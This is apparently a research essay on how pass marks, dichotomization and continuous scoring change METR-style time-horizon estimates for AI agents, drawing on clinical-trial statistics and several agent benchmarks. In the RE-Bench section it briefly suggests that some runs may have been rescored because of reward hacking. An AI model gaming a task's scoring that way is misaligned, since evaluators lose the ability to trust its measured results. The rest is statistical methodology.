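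Suppose that scores are normally distributed and every student improves by 0.2 standard deviations. A state that sets its cut at the original mean can report that the share of proficient students rose from 50% to 58%, a gain of eight percentage points. A state that sets its cut 1.5 standard deviations higher can report only a three-point gain, from 7% to 10%. The gap in proficiency between two groups also depends on where the cut falls relative to their scores. If the groups are half a standard deviation apart and the cut is midway between their means, the gap is 20 points. After both groups improve by a full standard deviation, it is 12 points, although the difference in their scores hasn't changed.

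When all the distributions are normal with the same spread, applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the percentages solves this by recovering the differences between the means in standard deviations. A success curve does something similar by using the log-odds of success instead of the pass rate. Suppose a lenient pass mark adds the same amount $d$ to the log-odds for every agent on every task, and all agents have the same slope $\beta$. Every horizon is then too long by the same factor, $e^{d/\beta}$, and the doubling time is still correct. For example, tripling the odds everywhere with a slope of 0.87 multiplies every horizon by about 3.5.

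METR's suite doesn't meet these conditions, because the graded tasks are concentrated among the longer ones. Under any reasonable mark, a weak agent fails an eight-hour task and a very strong agent passes it. The weak agent's horizon depends mostly on short tasks that have no pass mark. The choice of mark mainly affects the agents in between, so it can change the measured trend while models move through that range. A mark that is too strict delays the apparent gain, while one that is too lenient makes progress look too fast as agents begin to pass the task and too slow afterward, when better agents would have passed under a stricter mark anyway.

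The effect on a doubling time depends on the period. Let two agents appear $T$ months apart, with correct horizons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let errors in the pass marks change the logarithms of their horizons by $e_1$ and $e_2$. The measured doubling time is

$$D = \frac{T\log 2}{\log(h_2/h_1) + e_2 - e_1}$$

Errors in the horizons change the measured doubling time only if they affect the earlier and later horizons by different factors. Suppose the correct horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings at four months each. If a lenient pass mark doubles the later horizon but not the earlier one, the measured doubling time is three months. Over seven years with a doubling every seven months, the same error adds a thirteenth doubling to the correct twelve and shortens the measured doubling time only to about six and a half months.

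METR made a similar argument about errors in human completion times. Its longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even errors that grow with task length would not affect the long-run doubling time much. However, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that systematic errors on the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025. The choice of pass marks on long tasks could distort those estimates too.

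### Published sweeps of pass marks

No published analysis appears to vary METR's pass marks and refit the horizons. Several benchmarks report their own results under other pass marks, though most give only pass rates and rankings.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests on agents for *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of 77 everyday digital tasks such as planning trips and comparing products. A language model grades several parts of each result from 1 to 5, and the score is a weighted average of the grades, converted to a percentage. A run normally passes if it scores at least 85% and no part is graded below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results of 1,463 runs, by 19 combinations of model and agent software, with pass marks from 75% to 95%. The table gives the pass rates for all these runs and for two OpenAI models in the company's Codex software at high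 effort.

| Pass mark | All runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 50.7% | 58.4% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 42.9% | 39.0% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 6.5% |

GPT-6 Sol is ahead of its predecessor by eight points at a pass mark of 80%, but behind by ten at 90%. Based on Ho's analysis, we would expect this kind of reversal when score distributions have different shapes. Each model ran each task only once, so a ten-point gap represents eight tasks, and chance may explain part of the reversal. The ranking across all 19 combinations was fairly stable. Its rank correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94 for marks between 75% and 90%, and 0.87 at 95%.

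A stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable horizons, because a horizon depends on the size of the pass rate. Lowering the pass mark from 85% to 75% multiplied the overall odds of passing by 2.5. If the odds rose by that factor on every task in a time horizon suite, and the human times stayed the same, a slope of 0.87 would make horizons 2.9 times as long. EverydayBench has no human times, so it can't provide an actual horizon estimate.

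*Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, varies the pass mark but tests only how this affects model rankings. It ranks models by the share of tasks they pass in all three runs, normally with a mark of 0.75. Rankings at marks of 0.70 and 0.80 had a Kendall correlation of about 0.9 with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74.

The pass mark's position matters less when few scores lie near it. In *Stargazer* (2026), agents fit models to astrophysical data, and most of their submissions score either above 0.9 or below 0.5. Only 17% fall between 0.70 and 0.90. Moving the mark of 0.80 up or down by 10% therefore changed overall pass rates by less than five points, but the effect was larger on some groups of tasks. Lowering the mark raised GPT-5.2's pass rate on medium tasks from 30% to 39%, and raising the mark cut its rate on hard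 tasks from 5.8% to zero. In a time horizon fit, that fall to zero could matter more than the small overall change suggests.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating time horizons across a range of pass marks. It fits success curves against human time at three pass marks, but for single written answers by language models rather than for agents. Experienced workers rated the answers of 41 models to more than 6,000 workplace tasks on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The horizons in the table were calculated from the published coefficients for all models together, with human time in minutes. The doubling times are for the leading models.

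| Pass mark | Pass rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in human time | Implied 50% horizon | Doubling time | Time for failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | −0.27 | About 100 hours | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 | 49.7% | −0.26 | About 2.6 hours | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 | 27.0% | −0.21 | About 0.2 seconds | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the pass rate by only ten points but divides the horizon by almost 40, because the curves are so flat that a small vertical shift moves the 50% point a long way. At a mark of 9, the 50% point is far outside the range of the data. METR considers a time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of human time. The slopes here are about 0.08 or less, so the horizons in the table are better evidence of the danger of flat curves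 than of what the models can do.

At stricter pass marks, time horizons double faster, but failure rates take longer to halve. Mertens and colleagues describe progress as faster at these marks, which only the doubling times support. In their model the doubling time is $|\beta|\log_{10} 2/\delta$, where $\beta$ is the slope per tenfold increase in human time and $\delta$ is the monthly gain in log-odds. A flatter curve therefore gives a shorter doubling time even if models improve at the same rate. If the leading models' slopes differ between marks as the pooled slopes do, the flatter slope alone would shorten the doubling time from 2.7 months at mark 7 to 2.1 months at mark 9. Mertens and colleagues warn about this effect and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They did not adjust the human times to the stricter marks.

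An analyst would need each run's graded score to do such a sweep on METR's tasks. METR publishes its analysis code and data, but it is unclear from published descriptions of the data whether the run files contain graded scores as well as passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian list a pass-or-fail result and a human time for each run and mention no graded score. Barry, the author of METR's March analysis, describes a field that records whether a task's human time was measured or estimated. With graded scores, an analyst could move the pass marks and refit every curve, but a proper test would also have to adjust the human times to match.

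## Clinical trials that dichotomize outcomes: how much information is lost

Binarization discards the distance between a score and the pass mark, wherever the mark is set. Medical statisticians have studied this loss for decades because clinical trials often reduce patients' measurements to two categories, as METR does with agents' scores. They call this dichotomization, and their methods can help show when graded scores would make a time horizon estimate noticeably more precise.

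### Responder analysis

In a responder analysis, researchers classify every patient at the end of a trial as having responded to the treatment or not, as Senn explains in *Disappointing dichotomies* (2003). Sometimes the two classes are natural, as when an infection is either cured or not. In trials for high blood pressure or depression, researchers often create the classes by setting a threshold for how much a patient's final measurement must differ from the one before treatment to count as a response.

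The label "responder" can mislead readers about who benefited. Suppose that a drug lowers every patient's blood pressure by exactly 8 mmHg, that random variation in the measured change has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and that a responder is anyone whose measured pressure falls by at least 10 mmHg. Then 40% of treated patients respond, compared with 11% of patients on a placebo. The drug helps all treated patients equally, but a reader could easily conclude from these rates that it helps only about three in ten. Senn warns against this inference, and the same mistake can be made about agents. If the measured speed of a program varies between timings, an agent that writes equally good programs in every run can still have a pass rate of 40%.

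Response rates also depend on how a trial selects its patients. People who qualify because of one high blood pressure reading tend to have lower readings later even without treatment, so more of them count as responders in both groups. This can also change the difference between the groups, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds.

A third problem is that responder analyses usually start from the change since baseline, which uses the baseline measurement less efficiently than including it as a predictor of the final value. If the two measurements have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the change score keeps 75% of the information that the more efficient analysis uses, and dichotomizing the change then discards at least a third of what remains.

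### The efficiency of a pass mark

That last figure comes from a short calculation that applies to both patients and runs. As before, an agent's scores on a task are modeled as normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, but $s$ is now assumed to be known. Let $c$ be the pass mark and $z = (\mu - c)/s$. The aim is to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ independent runs.

The average of the graded scores is the best estimate, with variance $s^2/n$. Converting the scores to pass or fail leaves only the observed pass rate, which has expected value $\Phi(z)$ and variance $\Phi(z)(1-\Phi(z))/n$.

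One can still work back from the pass rate to the mean, because each value of $\mu$ implies a different pass rate. Near the true value, the pass rate rises by $\varphi(z)/s$ per unit of $\mu$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$. A small error in the pass rate therefore becomes an error $s/\varphi(z)$ times as large in the mean, and for large $n$ the estimate has a variance of

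$$\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\Phi(z)(1-\Phi(z))}{\varphi(z)^2}$$

The efficiency of the binarized outcome is the variance of the first estimate divided by that of the second:

$$E(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)(1-\Phi(z))}$$

This is the share of the information about the mean that remains after binarization. Its inverse is the factor by which the number of patients or runs must increase for the binarized analysis to reach the same precision.

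| Distance of the mark from the mean | Pass rate | Information kept | Patients needed in place of 100 | Runs needed in place of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 64% | 157 | 13 |
| 1 | 16% or 84% | 44% | 228 | 18 |
| 2 | 2% or 98% | 13% | 763 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.5% | 6,863 | 549 |

Even the best possible cut loses 36% of the information. *Consequences of dichotomization* (Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang, 2009) gives the same minimum for normal data. Senn estimates that dichotomizing requires a sample at least 40% larger, and that the increase can be much greater if the cut is badly placed. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) compares a split at the median to discarding a third of the data. It mainly concerns explanatory variables, which in a time horizon fit would be the human times rather than the scores, but the arithmetic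 of a median split is the same.

Using four or five groups instead of two recovers most of the lost information. Altman and Royston say that this many groups can lose quite little. For a normal variable divided into equal-sized groups, the same kind of calculation shows that four groups keep 86% of the information and five keep 90%.

The table also shows that no fixed pass mark can be efficient for every agent. The best mark for measuring an agent is that agent's own average score, which cannot serve as a common standard because it differs between agents. As models improve and their average scores rise from far below a fixed mark to far above it, the share of information kept rises from almost nothing to 64%, then falls again.

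Choosing the pass mark after seeing the results would be worse. Altman and Royston accept several ways of choosing a cutoff, such as reusing one from earlier studies, but say that researchers should never try several cutoffs and keep the one with the most convincing result. That practice exaggerates differences and makes confidence intervals too narrow. METR avoids this by basing the pass mark on a target or on human scores rather than on a comparison of agents.

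### Why trials still use responders

People usually defend dichotomization by saying that its results are easier to understand. An average drop of 4.2 points in a symptom score is hard to judge without knowing the scale, while "half the patients improved substantially" needs less explanation. *The use of continuous data versus binary data in MTC models* (2012), a case study of rheumatoid arthritis trials, notes that trial designers can set the cutoff at the level of efficacy they expect from the treatment, which makes the responder rate straightforward to interpret. But it also cautions that the loss of statistical power matters more when researchers later combine trials to compare treatments indirectly, because indirect comparisons already have a larger variance.

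Some decisions also require a cutoff. Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug when systolic blood pressure exceeds 160 mmHg. Health services need to know how many babies weigh less than 2,500 grams at birth, which they cannot work out from the average weight alone.

Senn is not persuaded that "clinical relevance" justifies dichotomizing. Blood pressure matters mainly because it predicts strokes, heart disease and damage to the kidneys and eyes, and the full measurement predicts these better than a dichotomized one. Senn argues that researchers who want a clinically relevant outcome could measure those consequences directly. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* (2020), a set of statistical recommendations, adds that patients just above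 and just below an arbitrary cut are nearly identical, so it is "nonsense" to treat one as a responder and the other as a nonresponder.

How far these arguments apply to agents depends on the task. Recovering a password is naturally pass or fail. A RE-Bench mark is more like a blood pressure threshold, because a program slightly slower than the human average is worth almost as much as one slightly faster. The mark is used to connect an agent's performance to eight hours of human work, and a time horizon needs some connection of this kind. The case for reporting a pass rate is therefore stronger here than in many trials, but researchers can report one without binarizing each run before the analysis.

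### Estimating the pass rate from the scores

Researchers can instead fit a distribution to the full measurements and calculate the share above the cut. Suissa proposed such a method in 1991. *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach* (Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues, 2012) uses this approach to compare groups, and recommends reporting the difference in means together with the difference in proportions. The two differences have equivalent precision because they come from the same fitted distributions.

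Sauzet and colleagues illustrate the method with birthweights. The 983 babies of non-smoking mothers weighed 3,452 grams on average, and the 494 babies of smoking mothers weighed 3,267 grams, with standard deviations of about 440 grams in both groups. The cut for low birthweight, 2,500 grams, is about 2.2 standard deviations below the non-smokers' mean and 1.7 below the smokers' mean. Under a normal distribution, about 1.5% of the non-smokers' babies and 4.0% of the smokers' babies fall below the cut. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 3.3.

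Counting low-weight babies instead, and finding the same two percentages, would give an interval from about 0.6 to 4.4 points. The count would need between five and six times as many babies to match the precision of the fitted distributions. Nearly all the babies are well above the cutoff, so each one adds little information to a simple count, while the fitted distribution uses every weight.

The same calculation works for an agent's runs. Suppose that eight runs of a task score 0.32, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.68, and that the pass mark is 0.70. The observed pass rate is zero. The scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so the mark is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the fitted pass rate is about 4%. This fitted rate can replace the observed rate $S$ in METR's formula because both estimate the chance of reaching the mark, which the average score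 of 0.50 does not.

With only eight runs, the estimate is imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the fitted pass rate runs from 0.2% to 25%, compared with 0% to 37% for the count alone. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the standard deviation from the same eight runs. If it were already known from similar tasks, the interval would shrink to between 0.6% and 13.5%. In larger samples with an unknown standard deviation, counting passes takes about 1.5 times as many runs as fitting the distribution for the same precision if the pass mark is one standard deviation from the mean, and 2.5 times as many if it is two away. These ratios are well below the 2.3 and 7.6 in the table of efficiencies.

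The method's accuracy also depends on the assumed distribution, particularly when the cut is far out in a tail. Sauzet and colleagues compared rates of premature birth between first-time mothers and mothers who had given birth before. Pregnancy lengths are skewed, because a few births are very early while hardly any are very late. A normal distribution fitted to transformed data gave a difference of about two percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero. A distribution that allows for skewness gave a difference of one point, with an interval that included zero, in agreement with the comparison of average pregnancy lengths.

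Some agent runs crash or leave the starting solution unchanged and score exactly zero, while others cluster around a standard solution. A normal curve fitted to such a mixture could overestimate or underestimate the pass rate. An analyst could estimate the share of zero-scoring runs separately and fit a distribution to the rest, but eight runs don't provide much evidence about either part. The fitted pass rate would also still depend on the pass mark, whichever distribution the analyst used. If METR lowered the mark from 0.70 to 0.60 in the example, the fitted pass rate would rise from 4% to 18%.

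### Eight runs and many different tasks

A trial usually has many patients and one final outcome per patient, so dichotomizing that outcome affects all of the trial's data. METR has several runs per task. The uncertainty in a time horizon comes largely from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and scoring each run more accurately doesn't add tasks.

GPT-5's results on tasks of about its horizon length, where it always passed a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest, provide realistic numbers for an example. Suppose that the true pass rates are exactly 100%, 0% and 50% on the three groups. The variance of the true pass rate between tasks is then

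$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5^2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5^2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = 0.167$$

Chance variation between runs affects only the mixed third of tasks. A single run on one of these tasks has a variance of 0.25, which averages to 0.083 over all tasks. With eight runs per task, this average falls to 0.010. An observed pass rate therefore has a total variance of 0.177, of which only 6% comes from variation between runs.

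Suppose the suite has 20 such tasks with equal weights, the agent's horizon is two hours and the slope is fixed at 0.87. Using the earlier approximation for how a pass rate affects the horizon, the 95% interval runs from about 51 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes, a factor of 2.34 in each direction. If a scoring method measured every task's pass rate exactly, the factor would fall only to 2.28. Fitted distributions could remove at most 36% of the run-to-run variance with the pass mark at the mean, which would achieve about a third of that improvement.

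Graded scores could add more information if the fit also used how far above or below the pass mark the agent scored on each task. An agent that always narrowly misses the mark on one task and always falls far short on another has a pass rate of zero on both, even over a thousand runs. Suppose that task difficulty and run-to-run performance are both normally distributed, with relative variances that give the same two variances of pass rates as above. Using the scores themselves then cuts the variance of the estimate by 21% and lowers the factor to 2.13. But this requires graded scores on all 20 tasks, and a shortfall of 0.1 has to mean the same on each of them. Many tasks in METR's suite return only 0 or 1, and the graded ones measure things as different as loss, runtime and win rate.

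The precision of individual runs matters more when comparing two agents on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises both agents' horizons, so part of the error from the choice of tasks cancels. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, though some of that correlation reflects task length. If the task effects in the example had a correlation of 0.7 between two agents, chance variation between runs would account for 17% of the variance of the difference between their average pass rates, instead of 6%.

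Graded scores could also save money, because long runs are expensive. When the pass mark is at the agent's mean score, five graded runs give about as much information about that mean as eight runs scored pass or fail. An evaluator could spend the savings on new tasks, which would narrow the interval more than additional runs of the existing tasks.

### Early models on RE-Bench

These examples put the agent near the pass mark. Most early models were far below it on RE-Bench, where Kwa and colleagues report the following average pass rates:

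| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 38% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

On HCAST, pass rates more than double between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On RE-Bench, every model before o4-mini and o3 passes between 0% and 11% of runs, and their order is hard to trust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it scores well above them on HCAST. With seven tasks and about eight runs per task, one more pass raises a model's rate by nearly two points. The gap between 4% and 11% is about four runs, or 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent. A model with a true pass rate of 5% would fail all 56 runs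 about 6% of the time.

Later data contain many more such ties. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists binarized results for 36 models, calculated from run logs that METR released. Twenty-one have pass rates below 10%, and ten have exactly zero, including GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024. GPT-2 could not use METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it zero on these tasks. The page lists a pass rate of 19% for o3, about half the figure in Kwa and colleagues' table. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large with this many independent runs, so METR may have used different runs or rescored some of them, for example because of reward hacking.

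Graded scores could distinguish between models when pass rates can't. Suppose two models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 on every task, and the better model averages 0.30 below the pass mark and the worse one 0.45 below. Their true pass rates are 2.3% and 0.1%. If each model does 56 runs, the better one has a 28% chance of failing all of them. The expected gap between the models is only about one standard error in pass rates, but more than five standard errors in average scores.

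No published table appears to give graded RE-Bench scores for all the models above, so we cannot check how closely they fit this example. The best available evidence comes from Wijk and colleagues' eight-hour comparison, where the best agents' average scores came close to the human average, which is METR's pass mark. Those agents must have been making progress that a pass rate of a few percent does not show. But their average scores are not directly comparable with the pass rates above, because Wijk and colleagues let agents use their time for several attempts and keep the best. Kwa and colleagues note that this technique can substantially raise performance on these tasks.

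Small samples would limit graded comparisons too. The forum thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* discusses METR's preliminary April 2025 evaluation of o3, in which o3 did worse on RE-Bench than other models despite having the longest time horizon. One reply cautions against reading much into this because the sample is small. With only seven tasks, a chance bad result on one can pull down a model's average score as well as its pass rate.

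For the early models' horizons, the missing information matters less than the ties suggest. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 39 minutes for o1. With a slope of 0.87, those horizons imply pass rates of about 2% and 10% on eight-hour tasks, so RE-Bench could do little to distinguish the two models, and the shorter HCAST tasks did so instead. The loss matters more for detecting progress on long research tasks before models begin to pass them. How much of that progress graded scores would have revealed depends on how many early runs improved on the starting solution, because a run that made no progress scores zero with or without a pass mark.

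## METR's refit with continuous scores

METR has published one direct comparison of pass-or-fail and continuous scoring. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues refitted the success curves to the continuous scores, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon from about one hour to nearly two. That increase is about as large as the gap under pass-or-fail scoring between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out two months later and has a horizon of about 110 minutes.

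Kwa and colleagues think the refit captures more of the signal in the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. They also think it overstates the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than human-level performance in half of the runs. They expect it to exaggerate the growth of horizons too, since longer tasks are more often scored continuously. With either scoring method, o3 lies above the long-run trend.

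Kwa and colleagues ran this check on a slightly different version of the analysis from the one behind their main results, so some of the doubling may have other causes. It is also unclear how they normalized the scores, because the section the paper cites for these details, on computing horizons, describes only the pass marks. HCAST scores already run from 0 to 1, but RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so METR presumably capped or rescaled them.

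### Fractional logistic regression

METR's formula can take graded scores because its outcome $S$ is already a fraction. Fitting a logistic curve to fractions is called fractional logistic regression. Papke and Wooldridge developed it in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables* (1996) for data such as the share of eligible employees who take part in a company's pension plan.

More than 40% of the plans in their main sample had a participation rate of exactly 1, which is a problem for two obvious alternatives. One converts each fraction to log-odds and fits a straight line, but the log-odds of 1 are infinite. The other assumes that the fractions follow a beta distribution, which gives zero probability to values of exactly 0 or 1. Graded runs pose the same problem, since a RE-Bench run that makes no progress scores exactly 0.

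Fractional logistic regression assumes only that the average score follows the curve:

$$E[S \mid t] = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

The best-fitting values of $h$ and $\beta$ satisfy $\sum w(S-p) = 0$ and $\sum w(S-p)\log t = 0$. If the expected score on every task equals $p$, both sums are zero on average at the true $h$ and $\beta$, however the scores vary around their mean. With enough independent tasks, the estimates therefore approach the true values.

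The error bars need more care. Ordinary logistic regression software assumes that outcomes vary like coin tosses, with variance $p(1-p)$. A score $y$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $y^2 \le y$, so its variance is

$$E[y^2] - p^2 \;\le\; p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1. For independent graded scores, the usual standard errors are therefore too large. In the pension data, Papke and Wooldridge found they were more than twice as large as those based on the observed variance.

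Their remedy is to use the squared gaps between the observed and predicted scores. With METR's task weights added and $x = (1, \log t)^\top$, the estimated variance of the curve's intercept and slope is

$$A^{-1}BA^{-1}, \qquad A = \sum w\,p(1-p)\,xx^\top, \qquad B = \sum w^2 (S-p)^2\,xx^\top$$

This version still treats the observations as independent. Runs of the same task resemble each other, so entering every run separately makes the error bars too small. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, the agent always passes a third of the tasks and always fails another third. Treating eight runs per task as 160 independent observations there makes the standard error of the average pass rate 2.4 times too small.

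METR's bootstrap avoids both problems by resampling families, tasks and runs instead of relying on a variance formula. But it doesn't check whether the average score follows a logistic curve, and it may not when only some of the tasks are graded.

Papke and Wooldridge also warn that some statistical packages of the time converted a fractional outcome to 0 or 1 before fitting a logistic curve. An analyst using one could have binarized the data without choosing a pass mark or even noticing.

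### The mean score as an average of pass rates

Continuous scoring has no pass mark, but it is equivalent to averaging over all of them. For any score $y$ between 0 and 1,

$$E[y] = \int_0^1 P(y \ge c)\,dc$$

The left side is the mean score, and the right side is the pass rate averaged over every pass mark $c$ from 0 to 1.

The proof starts with a single run. A run that scores 0.7 passes at every mark up to 0.7 and fails at every higher one, so it passes at 70% of the marks. In general,

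$$y = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[y \ge c]\,dc$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \ge c]$ is 1 if the run passes at mark $c$ and 0 if it fails. Taking the expected value of both sides turns the indicator into the pass rate $P(y \ge c)$, which gives the result.

The five runs in the first section's example scored 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Their pass rate is 100% for marks up to 0.35, 80% up to 0.55, 60% up to 0.70, 40% up to 0.85, 20% up to 0.95 and zero above that. Weighting each rate by the width of its range gives

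$$0.35(1) + 0.20(0.8) + 0.15(0.6) + 0.15(0.4) + 0.10(0.2) = 0.68$$

which is the mean score.

Very different agents can have the same average score. For example, one agent might score 0.5 in every run, while another scores 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest.

| Pass mark | Always scores 0.5 | Scores 1 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% |
| Average over all marks | 50% | 50% |

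Continuous scoring treats these agents as equally capable. But a user who needs a finished result and can check whether it is right would much prefer the second agent, because it will probably succeed within a few attempts, while the first never will.

The average also gives very lenient pass marks the same weight as strict ones. A lenient mark should be paired with a shorter human time, but the refit uses the same human time for every mark. Suppose that people's scores on an eight-hour task rise steadily from 0 to 1 as they work, so that half credit means half the work. A person who stops after four hours scores 0.5, but continuous scoring assigns that person a horizon of eight hours.

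### Does the refit use more signal?

Pass marks do lose signal about models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 4% pass rate on RE-Bench barely distinguishes it from models that never pass. But graded scores would make its horizon more accurate only if partial scores on long tasks help predict what the agent can do on other tasks. An analyst could test this by fitting the curve to graded scores and to passes, then comparing how well each version predicts passes in held-out task families. METR ran this kind of test in March 2026, but all the curves it compared used pass-or-fail results, so the first of its three judgments is plausible but untested.

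### Does it overstate recent models' horizons?

An invented example shows how much partial credit it takes to double a horizon. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of equally weighted tasks that take people 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87 passes 86%, 65%, 35% and 14% of its runs on the four groups. If only the eight-hour tasks receive partial credit, their average score must rise from 0.14 to 0.44 for the refitted horizon to reach two hours.

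The refit predicts a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, but the agent passes only 35% of its runs on them. The high scores on eight-hour tasks flatten the curve and raise its middle. The slope falls from 0.87 to 0.50, and the 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to 7, although no score got worse. Fractional logistic regression also assumes that the average score follows the logistic curve. Here the average rises from 0.35 on two-hour tasks to 0.44 on eight-hour tasks, which a logistic curve that falls with task length cannot fit.

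In this example, the refit clearly overstates the horizon. But Kwa and colleagues' reason applies only if the agent's mean score on a graded task is higher than its pass rate. This is always true if the pass mark is at the top of the scale, since every run that passes scores 1 and every other run scores at least 0. With a lower pass mark, whether the mean is higher depends on the agent. The next table assumes a pass mark of 0.6 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.15, ignoring the few outside the range from 0 to 1. The horizons are implied by a single eight-hour task with a slope of 0.87.

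| Mean score | Pass rate | Horizon from mean score | Horizon from pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.6 h | 48 seconds |
| 0.4 | 9% | 5.0 h | 34 min |
| 0.6 | 50% | 12.8 h | 8 h |
| 0.8 | 91% | 39 h | 112 h |

Continuous scoring gives the weaker agents longer horizons than pass-or-fail scoring does, and the strongest agent a shorter one. The two methods agree at a mean score of about 0.66.

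METR's judgment was therefore reasonable for the models of early 2025, which rarely reached the pass marks on long tasks, but it may not hold for later models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a 97% pass rate on RE-Bench for Claude Opus 4.6. Only 24% of human experts' eight-hour attempts matched or beat the reference solution's score of 1, so the pass marks are probably below 1 on most of these tasks. If Opus 4.6 typically beats the human average without matching the reference solution, its mean score is lower than its pass rate, and continuous scoring could shorten its horizon. METR has not published a refit for this model.

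### Does it exaggerate the trend?

On a single graded task, continuous scoring makes progress look slower than pass-or-fail scoring does. Between the first and last rows of the table, the horizon grows 24-fold when estimated from the mean score and about 8,400-fold when estimated from the pass rate.

METR's concern is about the whole suite, where the effect can be the opposite. The earliest models' horizons depend on short tasks that give the same result under both methods. Kwa and colleagues report that models from before 2023 score 0 on everything except the atomic actions. GPT-2's horizon is 2 seconds, and graded scores can't lengthen it because METR assigned it zero on the longer tasks without running it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, by contrast, is an hour longer with partial credit.

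As with errors in pass marks, the distortion is small over a long period. Counting two hours instead of one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shortens the average doubling time since GPT-2 only from 6.7 months to 6.1. The effect can be larger over shorter periods. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, has a horizon of about 6.4 minutes with pass marks. The rise from 6.4 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour implies a doubling every 3.6 months. If continuous scoring doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and left Claude 3 Opus's unchanged, the doubling time would be 2.8 months. Claude 3 Opus probably earned some partial credit too, so the effect is likely to be smaller.

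Kwa and colleagues are thus probably right that the refit exaggerates growth up to early 2025, when the leading models were starting to earn partial credit on long tasks but seldom passed them. The bias should reverse as models pass more of these tasks, because pass rates then rise faster than mean scores, as in the lower rows of the table. A refit covering 2026 might therefore show slower growth than the pass-or-fail scores do.

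### How the scale changes the answer

Unlike a horizon based on pass rates, a horizon based on continuous scores depends on how the scores are normalized, because its 50% point is the task length at which the average score is 0.5.

That number means different things on different benchmarks. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve on machine-learning methods, gives 0 to the worst of its baseline methods and 0.5 to the best. An agent that matches the best known method in every run therefore averages 0.5 on MLS-Bench, while one that matches the reference solution in every run averages 1 on RE-Bench.

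Scores below 0 or above 1 require another choice about how to handle them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scale much like RE-Bench's, with a weaker model's result at 0 and a stronger model's at 1, and it keeps such scores as they are. That works for comparing averages but not for fitting a logistic curve.

Suppose an agent makes two runs of an eight-hour task and scores 0.3 and 1.3, while the human average is 0.8. The table applies several reasonable rules to both runs, again with a slope of 0.87.

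| Rule | Values used in the fit | Average | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap scores at 1 | 0.30 and 1 | 0.65 | 16 h |
| Divide by the highest score | 0.23 and 1 | 0.62 | 14 h |
| Divide by the human average, then cap at 1 | 0.38 and 1 | 0.69 | 20 h |
| Put the reference solution at 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.40 | 5 h |
| Pass mark at the human average | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 8 h |

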